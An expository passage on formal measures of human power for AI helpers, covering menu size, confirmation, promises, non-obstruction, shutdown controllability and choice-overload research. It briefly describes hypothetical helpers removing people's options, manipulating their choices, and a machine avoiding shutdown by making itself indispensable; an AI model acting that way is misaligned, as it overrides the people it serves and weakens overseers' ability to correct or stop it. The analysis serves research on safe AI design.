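Leaving out delay, which affects every panel equally, the score is log₂(k × p^ζ). Adding a button increases k but reduces p, so we want the k that maximizes the product. Taking logarithms gives

ln k + ζβ − ζ ln(e^β + k − 1).

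Setting the derivative with respect to k to zero gives 1/k = ζ / (e^β + k − 1), and therefore

k = (e^β − 1) / (ζ − 1).

This is Heitzig and Potham's menu-size result. With β = 2 and ζ = 2, the formula gives 6.4, and six buttons score very slightly more than seven. The table compares this with channel capacity and two other measures, all in bits.

| Buttons | Chance of success | Power, ζ = 2 | Power, ζ = 1 | Information from goal to outcome | Channel capacity |
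|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.47 | 1 |
| 5 | 65% | 1.07 | 1.70 | 0.68 | 2.32 |
| 6 | 60% | 1.09 | 1.84 | 0.67 | 2.58 |
| 10 | 45% | 1.02 | 2.17 | 0.59 | 3.32 |
| 50 | 13% | −0.22 | 2.71 | 0.20 | 5.64 |
| 100 | 7% | −1.05 | 2.80 | 0.11 | 6.64 |

With ζ = 2, a helper would prefer the ten-button panel to the fifty-button panel. It would even prefer a single button to a panel of 41 or more buttons.

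The scores fall below zero because the list of goals covers only what the buttons do. Heitzig and Potham normally require every state to satisfy at least one goal, including the state the person is in before pressing anything. That goal is already met, so it adds 1 to the sum and keeps the score from going negative. The hundred-button panel would then score 0.57 bits instead of −1.05, and the order of the panels would stay the same.

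The case for a small panel depends heavily on ζ. With ζ = 1, extra buttons add less and less to the score but never lower it. The sum is k × e^β / (e^β + k − 1), which levels off at e^β as k grows, so the score approaches log₂(e^β), or 2.89 bits when β = 2.

Suppose a person's goal is equally likely to be any of fifty outcomes. With all fifty buttons, they succeed 13% of the time. With ten, they succeed 45% of the time if their goal is still on the panel, but the chance of that is only one in five, so their overall success rate is 9%. Removing the forty buttons therefore makes this person less likely to get what they want. It can count as an improvement only if we think ten fairly dependable options are worth more than fifty doubtful ones. That is a value judgement, and the fact that people make mistakes is not enough to justify it.

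This conclusion would change if people became worse at choosing as buttons were added, so that β fell with each one. Experiments on choice overload investigate roughly this effect. The conclusion would also change if pressing the wrong button did damage, because the formula counts every failure the same, whether the person turns on the fan instead of the lamp or starts a kitchen fire.

The value judgement also depends on the formula for attainability. If C were √p instead of p, which the axioms allow, squaring it would give p. The sum at ζ = 2 would then equal the sum at ζ = 1 in the table, and no panel would be too large. The menu-size result therefore depends on both a preference for reliability and the formula C = p.

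The parameter ζ controls the strength of the preference for reliability. For a fairly steady person, the chance of success on the best-sized panel is close to (ζ − 1)/ζ, or about one half when ζ = 2. The best panel for someone with β = 5 would then have about 147 buttons, and they would press the right one only 50% of the time. For this person to succeed 90% of the time, ζ would need to be about 10, which would reduce the best panel to about 16 buttons.

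With the same value of ζ, the measure can score one certain outcome above a good but unreliable choice between two. A person who presses the right one of two buttons 70% of the time scores 2 × 0.49 = 0.98, or slightly less than zero bits, while a panel with one button scores exactly zero bits. A helper that maximizes the measure would therefore remove one of the buttons from anyone whose success rate is below 71%. The person in this example would then get what they want only half the time, down from 70%.

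### A peak without a reliability preference

The information that passes from a person's goal to the outcome offers a possible way to avoid choosing ζ. This is goal revelation, which Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use. Suppose the person is equally likely to want any of the k outcomes on the panel. The information is then

log₂ k + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(k − 1)).

For β = 2, the information the outcome gives about what the person wants rises to about 0.68 bits at five buttons and then falls, as the table shows. There is little to learn with only two buttons and much more with a hundred, but with a hundred the outcome reveals very little of it. The formula does not include ζ, so large menus seem to do harm even without a preference for reliability.

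However, this peak depends on drawing the person's goal only from the buttons on the panel, so that adding a button also adds a possible goal. If the list of possible goals instead stays at a hundred, whatever is on the panel, a person whose goal is missing has no reason to prefer any button and presses at random, so the press gives no information about the goal. The information is then the figure in the table multiplied by k/100, which is 0.03 bits for five buttons, 0.10 for fifty and 0.11 for a hundred. The peak disappears, and larger panels score better again.

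Goal-attainment power with ζ = 2 keeps its peak in both cases, since unattainable goals add nothing to the sum. The case against large menus therefore still depends on a reliability preference, unless we already know that the person wants something on the panel. We often do know this. For example, someone who opens a restaurant menu has probably decided to eat.

### Asking for confirmation

A helper can also make people more reliable, without removing any options, by checking what they meant. Heitzig and Potham consider a person who wants a robot to do either A or B and who responds wrongly 10% of the time. The robot commits to acting after one order and a fixed number of confirmations. If the person fails to confirm, they start again with a new order. Each response takes one time step, and the discount factor γ is 0.99.

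Without confirmation, the person's discounted chance of success is 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.891. With one confirmation, the person gives the right order and confirms it 81% of the time. They give the wrong order and mistakenly confirm it 1% of the time, and in the remaining 18% of cases they start again. Adding up the possible rounds gives

0.99² × 0.81 / (1 − 0.99² × 0.18) ≈ 0.964.

A second confirmation lowers this to 0.958. It raises the chance that the robot eventually does the right thing from 98.8% to 99.9%, but it also raises the average number of responses from 2.4 to 4.1, and the loss from waiting outweighs the gain in accuracy. The best rule is one order plus one confirmation.

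This result doesn't depend on ζ. The person is equally good at getting A and B, so whatever raises their chance of success raises their power for any positive exponent. The case for asking someone to confirm is therefore stronger than the case for shrinking their menu. But the result does depend on how we count delay. *Model-Based Soft Maximization*, the 2025 version, did not discount the final successful round, and with the same numbers it recommended two confirmations.

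The best number of confirmations rises and then falls as people become less reliable. With the same discount, a person who errs 1% of the time should not have to confirm at all, and one who errs 20% of the time should confirm twice. At 49%, confirmation is useless because the person cancels correct orders nearly as often as wrong ones.

The calculation also assumes that each mistake is independent of the last, so asking for confirmation helps with slips but not with biases. Someone who has misread a label will misread it again when the robot asks, and many people click "OK" without looking. If the person always confirms whatever they ordered, their success rate stays at 90%, and the extra step lowers their discounted chance of success to 0.882.

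In this example, the robot cares only about the person's current power. If it also cares about their later power, it has another reason to ask, since a person who has not yet taken an irreversible step can still choose either way. Heitzig and Potham expect the robot to obey eventually, because a person whose orders never take effect cannot attain anything. But a robot that values the person's remaining choices may keep asking after its questions stop making the person more successful.

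### Promises and labels

A person may be unable to use an option because they don't know what the helper will do. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* illustrates this with a robot that can perform task A or task B, and a person with two buttons. The robot can promise that the first button will produce A and the second B, or the reverse. It can also make no promise, or perform one of the tasks without waiting.

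If the robot secretly plans to respond to the first button with A and the second with B, the person presses the right button half the time, whichever task they want. With ζ = 2, the sum is 2 × 0.25 = 0.5, or −1 bit. If the robot simply performs A, the person gets one goal for certain and scores 0 bits. If the robot instead promises to follow the plan, and the person has β = 2 and always presses one of the buttons, they press the right one 88% of the time and score 0.63 bits.

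The buttons and their effects are the same with or without the promise, and channel capacity is 1 bit in both cases. With the promise, the person knows which button leads to which outcome, so they can choose either one on purpose. The robot doesn't have to guess what the person wants, because the same promise serves both goals.

Heitzig and Potham prove more generally that if a robot can commit to any policy before a single person acts, it loses nothing by committing to the policy it would have followed anyway, and usually gains something. The robot's behaviour stays the same, so the person could carry on as before and do no worse, but knowing what the robot will do often lets them find a better plan.

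The proof assumes that the person is perfectly rational, so its guarantee is weakest for the people the measure was meant to help. Real people may not understand a long policy or may forget it, and Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that a robot usually cannot communicate every detail. Short promises, such as a label that is always correct, should be easier to use. The proof also takes the robot's model of the world as given. If the robot later discovers that its model was wrong, a binding promise will prevent it from changing course.

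The 2025 version gives the robot a reason to make promises partly by modeling people as expecting the worst that the robot has not ruled out. The paper states that this is meant to create an incentive, not to be realistic. The assumption exaggerates how helpless people are without promises, so a designer who uses it can no longer treat the resulting score as an estimate of what people can do.

### A key and a locked door

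*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* also reports a small simulation. A robot and a simulated person moved around a grid, with a locked door between the person and the square they wanted to reach. Only the robot could fetch the key. Nobody told the robot which square the person wanted, and it treated every open square as a possible goal.

In the first stage of the simulation, a learning program worked out how the person would move towards each possible goal. In the second, the robot learned a policy from rewards that depended only on the person's power. The experimenters used ζ = 2 and ran the training five times with different random seeds. In all five runs, the robot picked up the key, unlocked the door and then moved out of the person's way.

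Moving aside is the most interesting part, because the robot had to learn that an open door is no use to someone who cannot get past the robot. But the experiment tests little of what is new in the measure, because opening the door also increases channel capacity, and so a robot that ignored human mistakes would have had good reason to do the same. The paper compares the robot with no other method, uses one map and one simulated person, and doesn't vary how often that person makes mistakes. The five runs show that a robot can learn from this measure, but not that it would choose better with this measure than with others when people are unreliable.

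### Preserving instead of increasing

All of these examples involve a helper that tries to raise someone's power. A more modest helper would only avoid making them worse off. In 2020, Alex Turner proposed a condition of this kind called non-obstruction. Take a set of goals that the person might have. For each one, compare how well the person would do with the helper switched on and with it switched off. The helper is non-obstructive if, for every goal g in the set,

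V_g(on) ≥ V_g(off),

where V_g is how well things turn out by the standard of g. In both cases, the person follows the policy they really would follow for that goal, including any mistakes.

Because the non-obstruction condition uses the person's real policy, it covers manipulation as well as physical obstruction. Suppose a persuasive robot leaves every button working but talks people into choosing the lamp, whatever they came for. A measure of what they could do would show no loss. But the robot violates non-obstruction, because people who wanted the fan would have got it if the robot had been off.

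The same change can pass or fail the non-obstruction test depending on who is using the panel. Suppose a helper expands a ten-button panel to fifty. A person who never errs can still attain all ten of the old goals and gains forty new ones, so the change is non-obstructive. For a person with β = 2, the chance of attaining each old goal falls from 45% to 13%, so the helper has obstructed all ten. A helper that overestimates people's competence will pass its own test while making them worse off, so the source of its human model matters a great deal.

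Non-obstruction is stricter than goal-attainment power because it allows no trade-offs between goals. At β = 2, adding a sixth button to a panel of five makes a new goal attainable 60% of the time, but lowers each of the others from 65% to 60%. The total rises slightly, but non-obstruction forbids the change because the five original goals become harder to attain. It also forbids removing a button, since whoever wanted that one loses it. As long as the Boltzmann rule holds and β stays the same, a non-obstructive helper can't change the number of buttons, but it can improve the labels, which helps with every goal.

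A small tolerance would make the condition more practical. Suppose a person left alone would attain one goal 99% of the time and another 40% of the time, and a helper could change these figures to 98% and 90%. Strict non-obstruction rules out this help because it lowers the first figure by one percentage point. Allowing a loss of up to two percentage points would permit it, but it is not obvious how large the tolerance should be when the stakes differ between goals.

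### Compared with what?

Any rule about preserving options needs a baseline. Comparing the options a person would have with and without the helper avoids counting a loss against the helper when it would have happened anyway, as with the button that damp will ruin. If the baseline were the person's present options, no helper could meet it in such cases.

Heitzig and Potham describe another version of the present-position baseline. It permits an action if people's expected long-term power is at least what it would be if it stayed at its current level forever. A helper could then take the panel out of use for a day to repair it, as long as the expected later gains made up for the loss. This is more flexible than forbidding every temporary loss of power, but it also lets a helper justify real losses now by predicting benefits that may never arrive.

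The baseline in non-obstruction can be too low. If a person would have lost almost everything without the helper, the helper passes the test even when it leaves them with very little. The comparison is also less informative when the helper would be replaced. If a care home would replace a switched-off robot with another of the same model, then a robot that interferes with everything its user does counts as non-obstructive, because its replacement would interfere just as much.

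The result also depends on when we imagine switching the helper off. Suppose someone who knew their panel by heart used to get what they wanted 88% of the time. After a year with a robot that pressed the buttons for them, they have forgotten the layout and would succeed only 60% of the time alone. If they succeed 80% of the time with the robot, it looks useful compared with switching it off today, but harmful compared with never having had it. A helper can therefore look useful in the first comparison because it has made people depend on it.

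In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) address this problem for machines that a person can shut down. They note that a machine can avoid being turned off by making itself indispensable. Their definition of a controllable system includes caution, which requires that shutting the machine down leave the person no worse off, on average, than some fixed neutral level. Because that level is fixed, the machine cannot lower the standard it has to meet by making the person dependent on it.

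The definition also requires the machine to shut down whenever the person tells it to and to ensure that the person is "vigilant". A vigilant person requests shutdown whenever, given the information they have, letting the machine continue would be worse on average than stopping it. Carey and Everitt prove that a machine meeting all three requirements gives the person at least the neutral level of benefit on average. This is because caution ensures that stopping is acceptable, and a vigilant person lets the machine continue only when continuing is at least as good on average, given what they know.

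Carey and Everitt don't assume that people are rational or even Boltzmann-rational, but vigilance is hard for anyone who makes mistakes. The machine must ensure vigilance with certainty, so a person who overlooks one dangerous situation in ten does not qualify. However, a person who stops the machine too often is still vigilant, which suggests designing the controls so that likely errors stop it. For instance, a machine could run only while someone holds down a button, so that a lapse of attention stops it.

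### People who differ in reliability

Most helpers affect more than one person, and those people will not be equally reliable. Heitzig and Potham combine individual scores into a total that gives priority to people with little power:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI),

where the sum runs over people, I is each person's goal-attainment power, and ξ is a positive number that sets how strongly the total favours the worst off. A person with little power contributes a large term, which pulls the total down. The term for a very powerful person is close to zero, so giving them more makes almost no difference.

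If ξ = 1, reducing one person from 1 bit to 0 outweighs any gain to one other person who also started with 1 bit. Gains to two such people could make up for the loss, for example if each ended with more than 2 bits. Higher values of ξ protect people more strongly. With ξ = 2, even unlimited gains to three such people would not be enough. Heitzig and Potham accept that this may look extreme, but defend it on the grounds that individuals have certain minimal rights.

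Because a person's power depends on their mistakes, two people with identical panels can have unequal power. With six buttons and ζ = 2, someone who never errs has 2.58 bits and someone with β = 2 has 1.09. The second person's term in the sum is nearly three times as large, so the helper gains more by helping them. Doubling the first person's buttons to twelve raises the total from 0.65 to 0.86 bits, while improving the second person's labels enough to raise their β from 2 to 3 raises the total to 1.23 bits. This priority seems right if we think a person with poor eyesight or little training deserves more attention. It also gives the helper a reason to change people themselves, by teaching them or by less welcome means.

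When people have to share, giving priority to the least reliable can leave everyone else worse off. Suppose one panel serves two people, one with β = 2 and one with β = 5. Alone, the first would do best with six buttons and the second with 147. With ζ = 2 and ξ = 1, the best shared panel has ten. The less reliable person scores 1.02 bits on it, close to the 1.09 they could have had alone, while the more reliable person scores 3.15 bits instead of 5.22. On the panel with 147 buttons, the less reliable person would have scored −1.55 bits.

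Favouring the worst off doesn't always mean dividing things equally. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* finds that when a resource is split between two people, an equal split is best if power grows steadily with the resource or levels off. If power grows faster and faster, the total can be higher when one person gets everything. In one example, an equal split gives each person 0.25 bits, while giving everything to one person yields 1 bit for them and none for the other, which makes the total higher. Training could work like this if a few lessons make little difference but a full course makes someone a dependable user. The helper would then train one person fully instead of half-training two.

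The protection for a person's last choice also weakens as they become less reliable. It applies to someone with a full bit of power, who can reliably get either of two outcomes. Someone who gets the one they intend only 70% of the time has slightly less than zero bits with two buttons and exactly zero with one. Taking away their last choice therefore raises the total, so the helper can justify doing it even if no one else gains.

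## Whether erratic choice shows changing tastes or mistakes

Someone who presses the lamp button 70% of the time and the fan button 30% of the time may want the lamp but often slip, or may want the fan on three days out of ten. The presses alone don't show which. If people get what they intend only 70% of the time, their goal-attainment power is slightly less than zero bits, and a helper can justify removing one button. If their tastes change instead, they get what they want every time, so their score is a full bit, and removing either button would reduce it to zero.

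### The same choices, opposite verdicts

Suppose a person has one option worth 1 to them, and a helper might add another worth 0. At β = 1, the person would take the better option 73% of the time and the worse one 27% of the time. If the worse choices are mistakes, adding the option lowers the average value the person gets from 1 to 0.73, so the helper should not add it. If they reflect passing tastes, then 1 and 0 are only the options' usual values, and the person takes the second option only when it is worth more to them at that moment than the first. Adding it then raises the value of the menu from 1 to 1.31, so the helper should add it.

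The figure of 1.31 comes from random utility, an approach that the economist Daniel McFadden developed in the 1970s. Each option has a stable value plus a taste shock, which the person knows at the moment of choice and an observer does not. The person takes whichever option has the highest total. If the shocks are independent and follow a particular distribution with a long upper tail, known as the extreme-value distribution, the person's choices have exactly the probabilities that the Boltzmann rule gives. The best total on the menu is then worth, on average,

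(1/β) × ln Σ exp(β × value),

where the sum runs over the options. With β = 1 and values of 1 and 0, this is ln(e + 1) ≈ 1.31. The formula assumes that shocks average zero. Some economists let them average more, which adds the same constant to every menu.

The table shows both readings for a panel on which one button has a usual value of 1 and all the others have 0, with β = 2.

| Buttons | Presses the usual favourite | Value if other presses are tastes | Value if other presses are mistakes |
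|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.06 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 45% | 1.40 | 0.45 |
| 50 | 13% | 2.02 | 0.13 |

If the other presses reflect changing tastes, the fifty-button panel is worth twice as much as the single button, because at any moment at least one of the fifty outcomes is likely to be unusually appealing. If they are mistakes, the panel is worth about an eighth as much.

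David Kreps gave the first reading its classic form in 1979, in a theory of why people like to keep options open. Ahn and Sarver (2013), in *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*, explain it with a diner who does not yet know whether they will feel like salad or steak, and who therefore prefers a restaurant that serves both. In the version they use, the value of a menu is

V = Σ (probability of a mood) × (value of the best option in that mood),

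where the sum runs over the moods the diner expects. A new dish can never lower V, because the best item on a longer list is at least as good as the best item on a shorter one. But this conclusion depends on the word "best". The formula assumes that the diner, once in a given mood, always orders the right dish.

Other theories treat random choice as error. *Dynamic Logit with Choice Aversion* (Fudenberg and Strzalecki, 2015) describes one in which a person intends to choose one option, and the chance that they do so depends on how much attention they pay. In another, a person goes through a list in order and may settle on an early item before reaching a better one, much as Simon's house seller takes the first acceptable offer. Such a person can be better off with a shorter list.

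### One number for both readings

Fudenberg and Strzalecki's own model covers both views by adding one parameter, κ, which they call choice aversion. Leaving out discounting and taking β = 1, a menu of n options is worth

ln Σ exp(value) − κ ln n.

At κ = 0 this is the random-utility formula, and every added option is welcome. A higher κ means a larger deduction for larger menus. The deduction is the same whichever option the person picks, so κ doesn't affect what they choose from a given menu, and a helper will learn nothing about κ from watching someone at one panel, however long it watches.

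In the example with options worth 1 and 0, the two-option menu is worth 1.31 at κ = 0 and 0.62 at κ = 1. It is worth as much as the single option when κ is about 0.45. The value at κ = 1 is lower than the 0.73 we get by treating the worse choices as plain mistakes, because it also subtracts a penalty for paying attention. This penalty is zero when the person chooses at random and grows as their choices depart from random, reaching 0.11 in this example.

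The model also gives a rule for when someone would want another option. A person with n options wants one more only if, once it is there, they would choose it with a probability above

1 − (n/(n + 1))^κ.

At κ = 1 this is 1/(n + 1), an equal share, so someone with five buttons would accept a sixth only if they expected to press it more than one time in six. This rule applies to a person who knows roughly what they like. A helper that doesn't know which button is the person's favourite has a further reason to keep the others. This is why Heitzig and Potham's menu-size formula can give a menu of six buttons for someone who would need only one if the helper knew their favourite.

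The model has an odd implication, which Fudenberg and Strzalecki discuss: people who like large menus also want to decide early, and people who dislike large menus put decisions off. Yet Kreps's diner, who will not know their mood until dinner, should want a large menu and a late decision. The model differs because it attaches a fresh taste shock to every act of choosing, even when the result comes much later. At κ = 0, choosing is itself a pleasure, and an impatient person wants it soon. Fudenberg and Strzalecki knew of no data on how many people prefer each combination of menu size and decision timing. Until someone collects such data, κ is a convenient summary of how a person feels about menu size but a doubtful measure of how much of their behaviour is error.

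### What could tell tastes from mistakes

Choices between menus can distinguish changing tastes from mistakes, which choices from a single menu cannot do. Suppose a helper offers someone either a panel with only a lamp button or a panel that also has a second button. If they would press the second button 10% of the time, choosing the larger panel implies that κ is below 0.15. If they would press it 27% of the time, the threshold is 0.45, and at 50% it is 1. Three such questions would place the person's κ in one of four ranges. Ordinary purchases can provide the same kind of evidence. Fudenberg and Strzalecki consider a reader who can subscribe to a magazine or decide on each issue separately. If the reader would skip one issue in five but usually prefers to subscribe even without a discount, κ must be above 0.32.

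Ahn and Sarver compare a person's choices between menus with their later choices from them, and state two conditions for these choices to match. First, if adding an option makes a menu more attractive to the person, they must sometimes choose that option. Second, if they sometimes choose an option, and not just to break a tie, adding it must have made the menu more attractive. Given some standard assumptions about each kind of choice, Ahn and Sarver prove that someone who meets both conditions has correctly foreseen their own changes of taste.

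Suppose a person sometimes presses the fan button. If they would pay to keep it, they expect to want it. If they would pay to have it removed, they may expect to press it by mistake, though they may also expect it to tempt them. Ahn and Sarver's theory rules out paying for removal because it assumes that nobody minds a larger menu. The hardest case is a person who doesn't care whether the button stays but later presses it. Ahn and Sarver interpret this as an unforeseen taste. It could equally be an unforeseen slip, and we can't tell which from the person's choices about keeping the button and pressing it.

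When choices do fit the theory, choices from menus and choices between menus together show how much an option matters. Choices from a menu show how often a taste arises but not how strong it is, and choices between menus reflect a mix of frequency and strength. If someone orders salad one day in ten and would pay up to 50p a day to keep it on the menu, having it is worth about £5 on the days they order it. A helper that counted only how often people used an option would remove the salad first.

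Dean and McNeill (2014), in an experimental paper also called *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*, tested the theory with people doing paid work. Participants chose between menus of work contracts and then chose how much effort to put in under the contract they had. Of the participants, 48% strictly preferred to keep their options open, and those who would pay to include an option were also more likely to use it. We would expect this if people foresee their changing tastes, and it would be hard to explain if all the variation in their choices were error. Participants may still have made some errors, however, and about half showed no strict preference for flexibility.

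Menu choices have a more general weakness as evidence, because they depend on what people believe about themselves. Someone who doesn't know how often they press the wrong button will accept a menu of fifty buttons, even if they press the wrong one often.

A helper can also let the person choose again after a moment's reflection. With two buttons and β = 2, someone who slips and tries again has a 12% chance of making the same slip, if the two attempts are independent. Someone who wanted the fan will probably still want it a minute later. Asking people to confirm their orders therefore gives the helper evidence about their mistakes and prevents some of them. The test does not catch misread labels, and it fails if the person's tastes change within the minute.

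Frick, Iijima and Strzalecki (2019) prove in *Dynamic Random Utility* that even if tastes change arbitrarily, choices at different times must satisfy certain testable conditions. Past choices can help to predict later ones, because tastes often persist, but only in ways that fit some pattern of changing tastes. Changing tastes alone cannot explain choices that break these conditions.

### When two options are really one

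Both readings go wrong when a menu contains duplicates. If a panel has one lamp button and one fan button, someone who wants the lamp and has β = 2 presses the right button 88% of the time. If four more fan buttons are added, the Boltzmann rule predicts that their success will fall to 60%, because there are now five wrong buttons. If we treat the other presses as tastes instead, the panel's value rises from 1.06 to 1.26, although it still does only two things. A helper could therefore raise this value by duplicating buttons, without giving the person any new options.

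Gerard Debreu pointed out the problem with duplicates in 1960, and economists have proposed several fixes. Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer developed one in *Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization* (2014). Roughly, a person first picks an attribute and then picks among the options that have it. On the panel, the person would first decide between lamp and fan, getting it right 88% of the time, and then press any button of the chosen kind, so adding fan buttons wouldn't change that rate.

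Many options are similar without being identical. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, therefore proposed dividing each option's usual Boltzmann weight by its total similarity to everything on the menu, including itself. If the five fan buttons are perfect copies, each weight is divided by five, and success stays at 88%. If each is only half similar to the others, the divisor is 1 + 4 × ½ = 3, and success is 82%.

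An experiment tested the new rule with 80 people recruited online, excluding three who failed an attention check. Participants chose a path across a small grid with an obstacle in the middle. One group saw one good path on the left and one on the right, and 47.5% of them went left. The other group saw the same left path but three similar paths on the right. The Boltzmann rule predicted that 23% of this second group would go left, while the new rule predicted no change from 47.5%. The actual figure was 41%.

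The result counts against the Boltzmann rule, but only 37 people saw the extra paths, so the true figure could plausibly be from about 25% to 56%. The similar paths may still have drawn some people away from the left. The new rule also needs a list of the features that make options similar, and a robot may have the wrong list. In another test, twelve people guided a robot arm carrying a mug, and the robot tried to infer what each of them cared about. The new rule gave more consistent results in two of the three tasks when the robot had a single demonstration and few alternative paths for comparison, but the Boltzmann rule was more consistent when the robot learned from all twelve people at once.

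Whether duplicate options matter to a helper depends on why the person makes mistakes. If they hesitate between lamp and fan, four more fan buttons should make no difference. If their hand slips, five fan buttons cover five times as much of the panel as one, and the Boltzmann prediction of 60% may be about right. The path experiment can't be used to distinguish these cases, because all the paths it compared were equally good and no choice could be a mistake.

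### Experiments on large menus

Psychologists have tested whether people do worse with more options. In the best-known experiment, Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper set up a tasting table in an upscale grocery store in 2000 (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?*, 2010). The table held either 6 or 24 exotic jams, and everyone who came to it received a coupon for a dollar off. The larger display attracted more people, but 30% of those who saw 6 jams bought one, compared with 3% of those who saw 24.

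Neither reading of the Boltzmann rule can explain this. If 30% of shoppers buy one of 6 equally appealing jams, the rule predicts that 63% will buy one of 24, because each extra jam is another alternative to buying nothing. The prediction is the same whether we attribute the randomness to taste or to error. If the result is right, large menus affect people in a way that neither reading includes, such as making them give up on choosing.

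Iyengar and Lepper also offered people either 6 or 30 chocolates. Those who chose from 30 rated their satisfaction with their chocolate at 5.5 on a seven-point scale, compared with 6.3 for those who chose from six. When the experimenters offered participants a box of chocolates or money for taking part, 12% of those who had chosen from 30 took the chocolates, compared with 48% of those who had chosen from six.

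Later experiments often failed to find such effects. Benjamin Scheibehenne repeated the jam study in a German supermarket, with about twice as many people, and found no harm from the larger display. Scheibehenne and colleagues then combined 63 comparisons from 50 experiments, with 5,036 participants. The small menus averaged 7 options and the large ones 34. The average effect was 0.02 standard deviations in the direction of overload, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.12. Reported overload was greater in published studies than in unpublished ones, and smaller in later studies than in earlier ones.

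An average near zero could mean that menu size rarely matters, or that it helps some people and harms others. The results varied more than chance would explain, although much of the extra variation came from a few studies with large effects in either direction. People who knew the products well or had clear preferences tended to benefit from more options. One of Alexander Chernev's experiments offered people 4 or 16 chocolates. Those with no clear ideal showed an overload effect of 0.72 standard deviations, while those who had one showed an effect of 0.36 in the opposite direction.

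Other experiments in the collection suggest that the difficulty of comparing options matters too. When MP3 players differed in four attributes, people were 0.28 standard deviations more satisfied choosing from 30 than from 6, but when the players differed in nine attributes, people were 0.54 standard deviations less satisfied choosing from the larger set. In another experiment, people choosing chocolates under time pressure showed a very large overload effect of 1.21, and people with no time pressure showed almost none. Each group had only 21 people, so the size of the difference is very uncertain.

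Chernev, Bockenholt and Goodman (2015), in *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload*, examined such conditions systematically and found more overload when the options were complex, the task was difficult, people were unsure of their preferences, or people mainly wanted to save effort. Once they took these conditions into account, the overall effect of menu size was significant. This contradicts the earlier average less than it may seem to, because an average over experiments depends on which conditions the experimenters chose. The conditions are more useful to a helper, who can't predict from either average what will happen with a particular menu.

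A much larger experiment has since found the opposite of overload. In *Let Me Think About It*, Yeganloo, Moran and Jafri (2025) had more than 2,248 people each decide how much of a real £2.50 to give to British charities. They gave £1.59 on average. A longer list of charities increased donations and improved the donors' experience, which Yeganloo and colleagues describe as evidence of "choice deprivation". The charity experiments that Scheibehenne and colleagues had collected involved at most 119 people each and had mixed results. Many donors probably already care about a particular cause, and a longer list is more likely to include it. That would fit the finding that people with clear preferences gain from larger menus, but it would tell us little about how people choose between unfamiliar jams.

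### What a helper should do about menu size

These experiments recorded whether people chose anything, how much they consumed, and how satisfied they were, usually without establishing which option was best for each person. None measured how often people failed to get what they wanted. Lower satisfaction with a chocolate chosen from 30 might mean that people chose badly, or that the large selection had raised their hopes. We therefore cannot tell from these experiments whether β falls as menus grow, which a helper using goal-attainment power would need to know. Nor do they support any particular number of buttons, including the six that the formula gives at β = 2.

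They do suggest that a helper should look at who is choosing, and how, before removing any options. Someone who comes to the panel knowing they want the lamp can probably cope with a long, clearly labelled list. Someone who is unsure, in a hurry, and comparing items that differ in nine ways may need a shorter list, but more time or a simpler description might help just as much.

Grouping options is another alternative to removing them. With fifty buttons in a single block and β = 2, a person finds the right one 13% of the time. If they first choose among ten groups and then among five buttons, and the same Boltzmann rule applies to each choice, they succeed 45% × 65% ≈ 29% of the time. They need two presses instead of one, but every outcome is still available.

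*Flexibility of choice versus reduction of ambiguity*, a paper in social choice theory, considers a planner who picks a menu for people who cannot compare every alternative. Under its axioms, the best menu is the largest one in which people can compare every option with every other. This suits a choice between heating levels, which anyone can rank, but is much less attractive for a choice between careers, because people may be unable to rank medicine against music and still have good reason to want both open to them.

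A helper that cannot tell whether someone's choices reflect tastes or mistakes can weigh the two possibilities by their probabilities. In the example with options worth 1 and 0, adding the second option gains 0.31 if the variation in choices reflects taste and loses 0.27 if it reflects error, so the helper should add the option if it thinks the chance of taste is above 46%. This threshold depends on the menu. For going from ten buttons to fifty at β = 2, it is about 34%, because the possible gain is 0.62 and the possible loss is 0.32.

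A helper can also arrange the menu to learn whether erratic choices reflect changing tastes or mistakes. It could leave ten of the fifty buttons in view and put the other forty under a cover. Pressing a covered button then takes two deliberate steps, so anyone who does it probably meant to. If people rarely lift the cover, many of their earlier presses on those forty buttons were probably slips, although some people may want a covered button but not think it worth the trouble.

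## When removing an option helps a person do what they intend

A cover over forty of the fifty buttons stops accidental presses. It does less for someone who lifts it on purpose, presses a button they had resolved to leave alone, and regrets it the next day. This person departs from their plan in the same direction every time, so the cause is neither a slip of the hand nor random variation in their tastes. A helper that could predict the departure might help them by removing the button.

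### Plans that change when the moment comes

Ask someone in February whether they would prefer seven hours of unpleasant work on April 1 or eight hours on April 15, and they will almost certainly choose the seven hours. When April 1 arrives, they will probably want to put the work off. O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999), in *Doing It Now or Later*, use this example to introduce present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to whatever happens now. In their model, a person at any moment values what lies ahead as

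u(now) + b × [δ u(next period) + δ² u(the period after) + …],

where u is how good each period is, δ is ordinary discounting for delay, and b is a number between 0 and 1. If b = 1, the relative weight of any two dates never changes, so the person sticks to their plans. If b is lower, all future dates count for less by the same factor, until one of them becomes the present.

Suppose a person opens a savings account in January. The money will be worth 100 to them if they leave it until December, or 60 if they withdraw it in June. Ignoring ordinary discounting, they multiply the value of any future payoff by b = 0.5. In January both dates are in the future, so the person compares 0.5 × 60 = 30 with 0.5 × 100 = 50 and plans to wait. In June the 60 is available immediately, so they compare 60 with 50 and withdraw. If the bank had locked the account until December, they would have got the 100 they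 planned for.

Raising β makes the June withdrawal more certain, because a Boltzmann-rational person with a high β nearly always takes the action they value more at that moment. A model of the person therefore needs b as well as β. A helper that leaves out b will count the 100 as a usable option, although the person would hardly ever get it.

Whether a person asks for an option to be removed depends on whether they expect to give in to it. O'Donoghue and Rabin call people sophisticated if they correctly predict their own present bias, and naive if they expect to have none. Only sophisticated people have a reason to restrict their own choices, since naive people expect to follow their plans anyway. O'Donoghue and Rabin think most people are partly both. They join savings clubs that tie up their money until Christmas, but they also keep predicting that they will have the willpower to quit smoking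 tomorrow.

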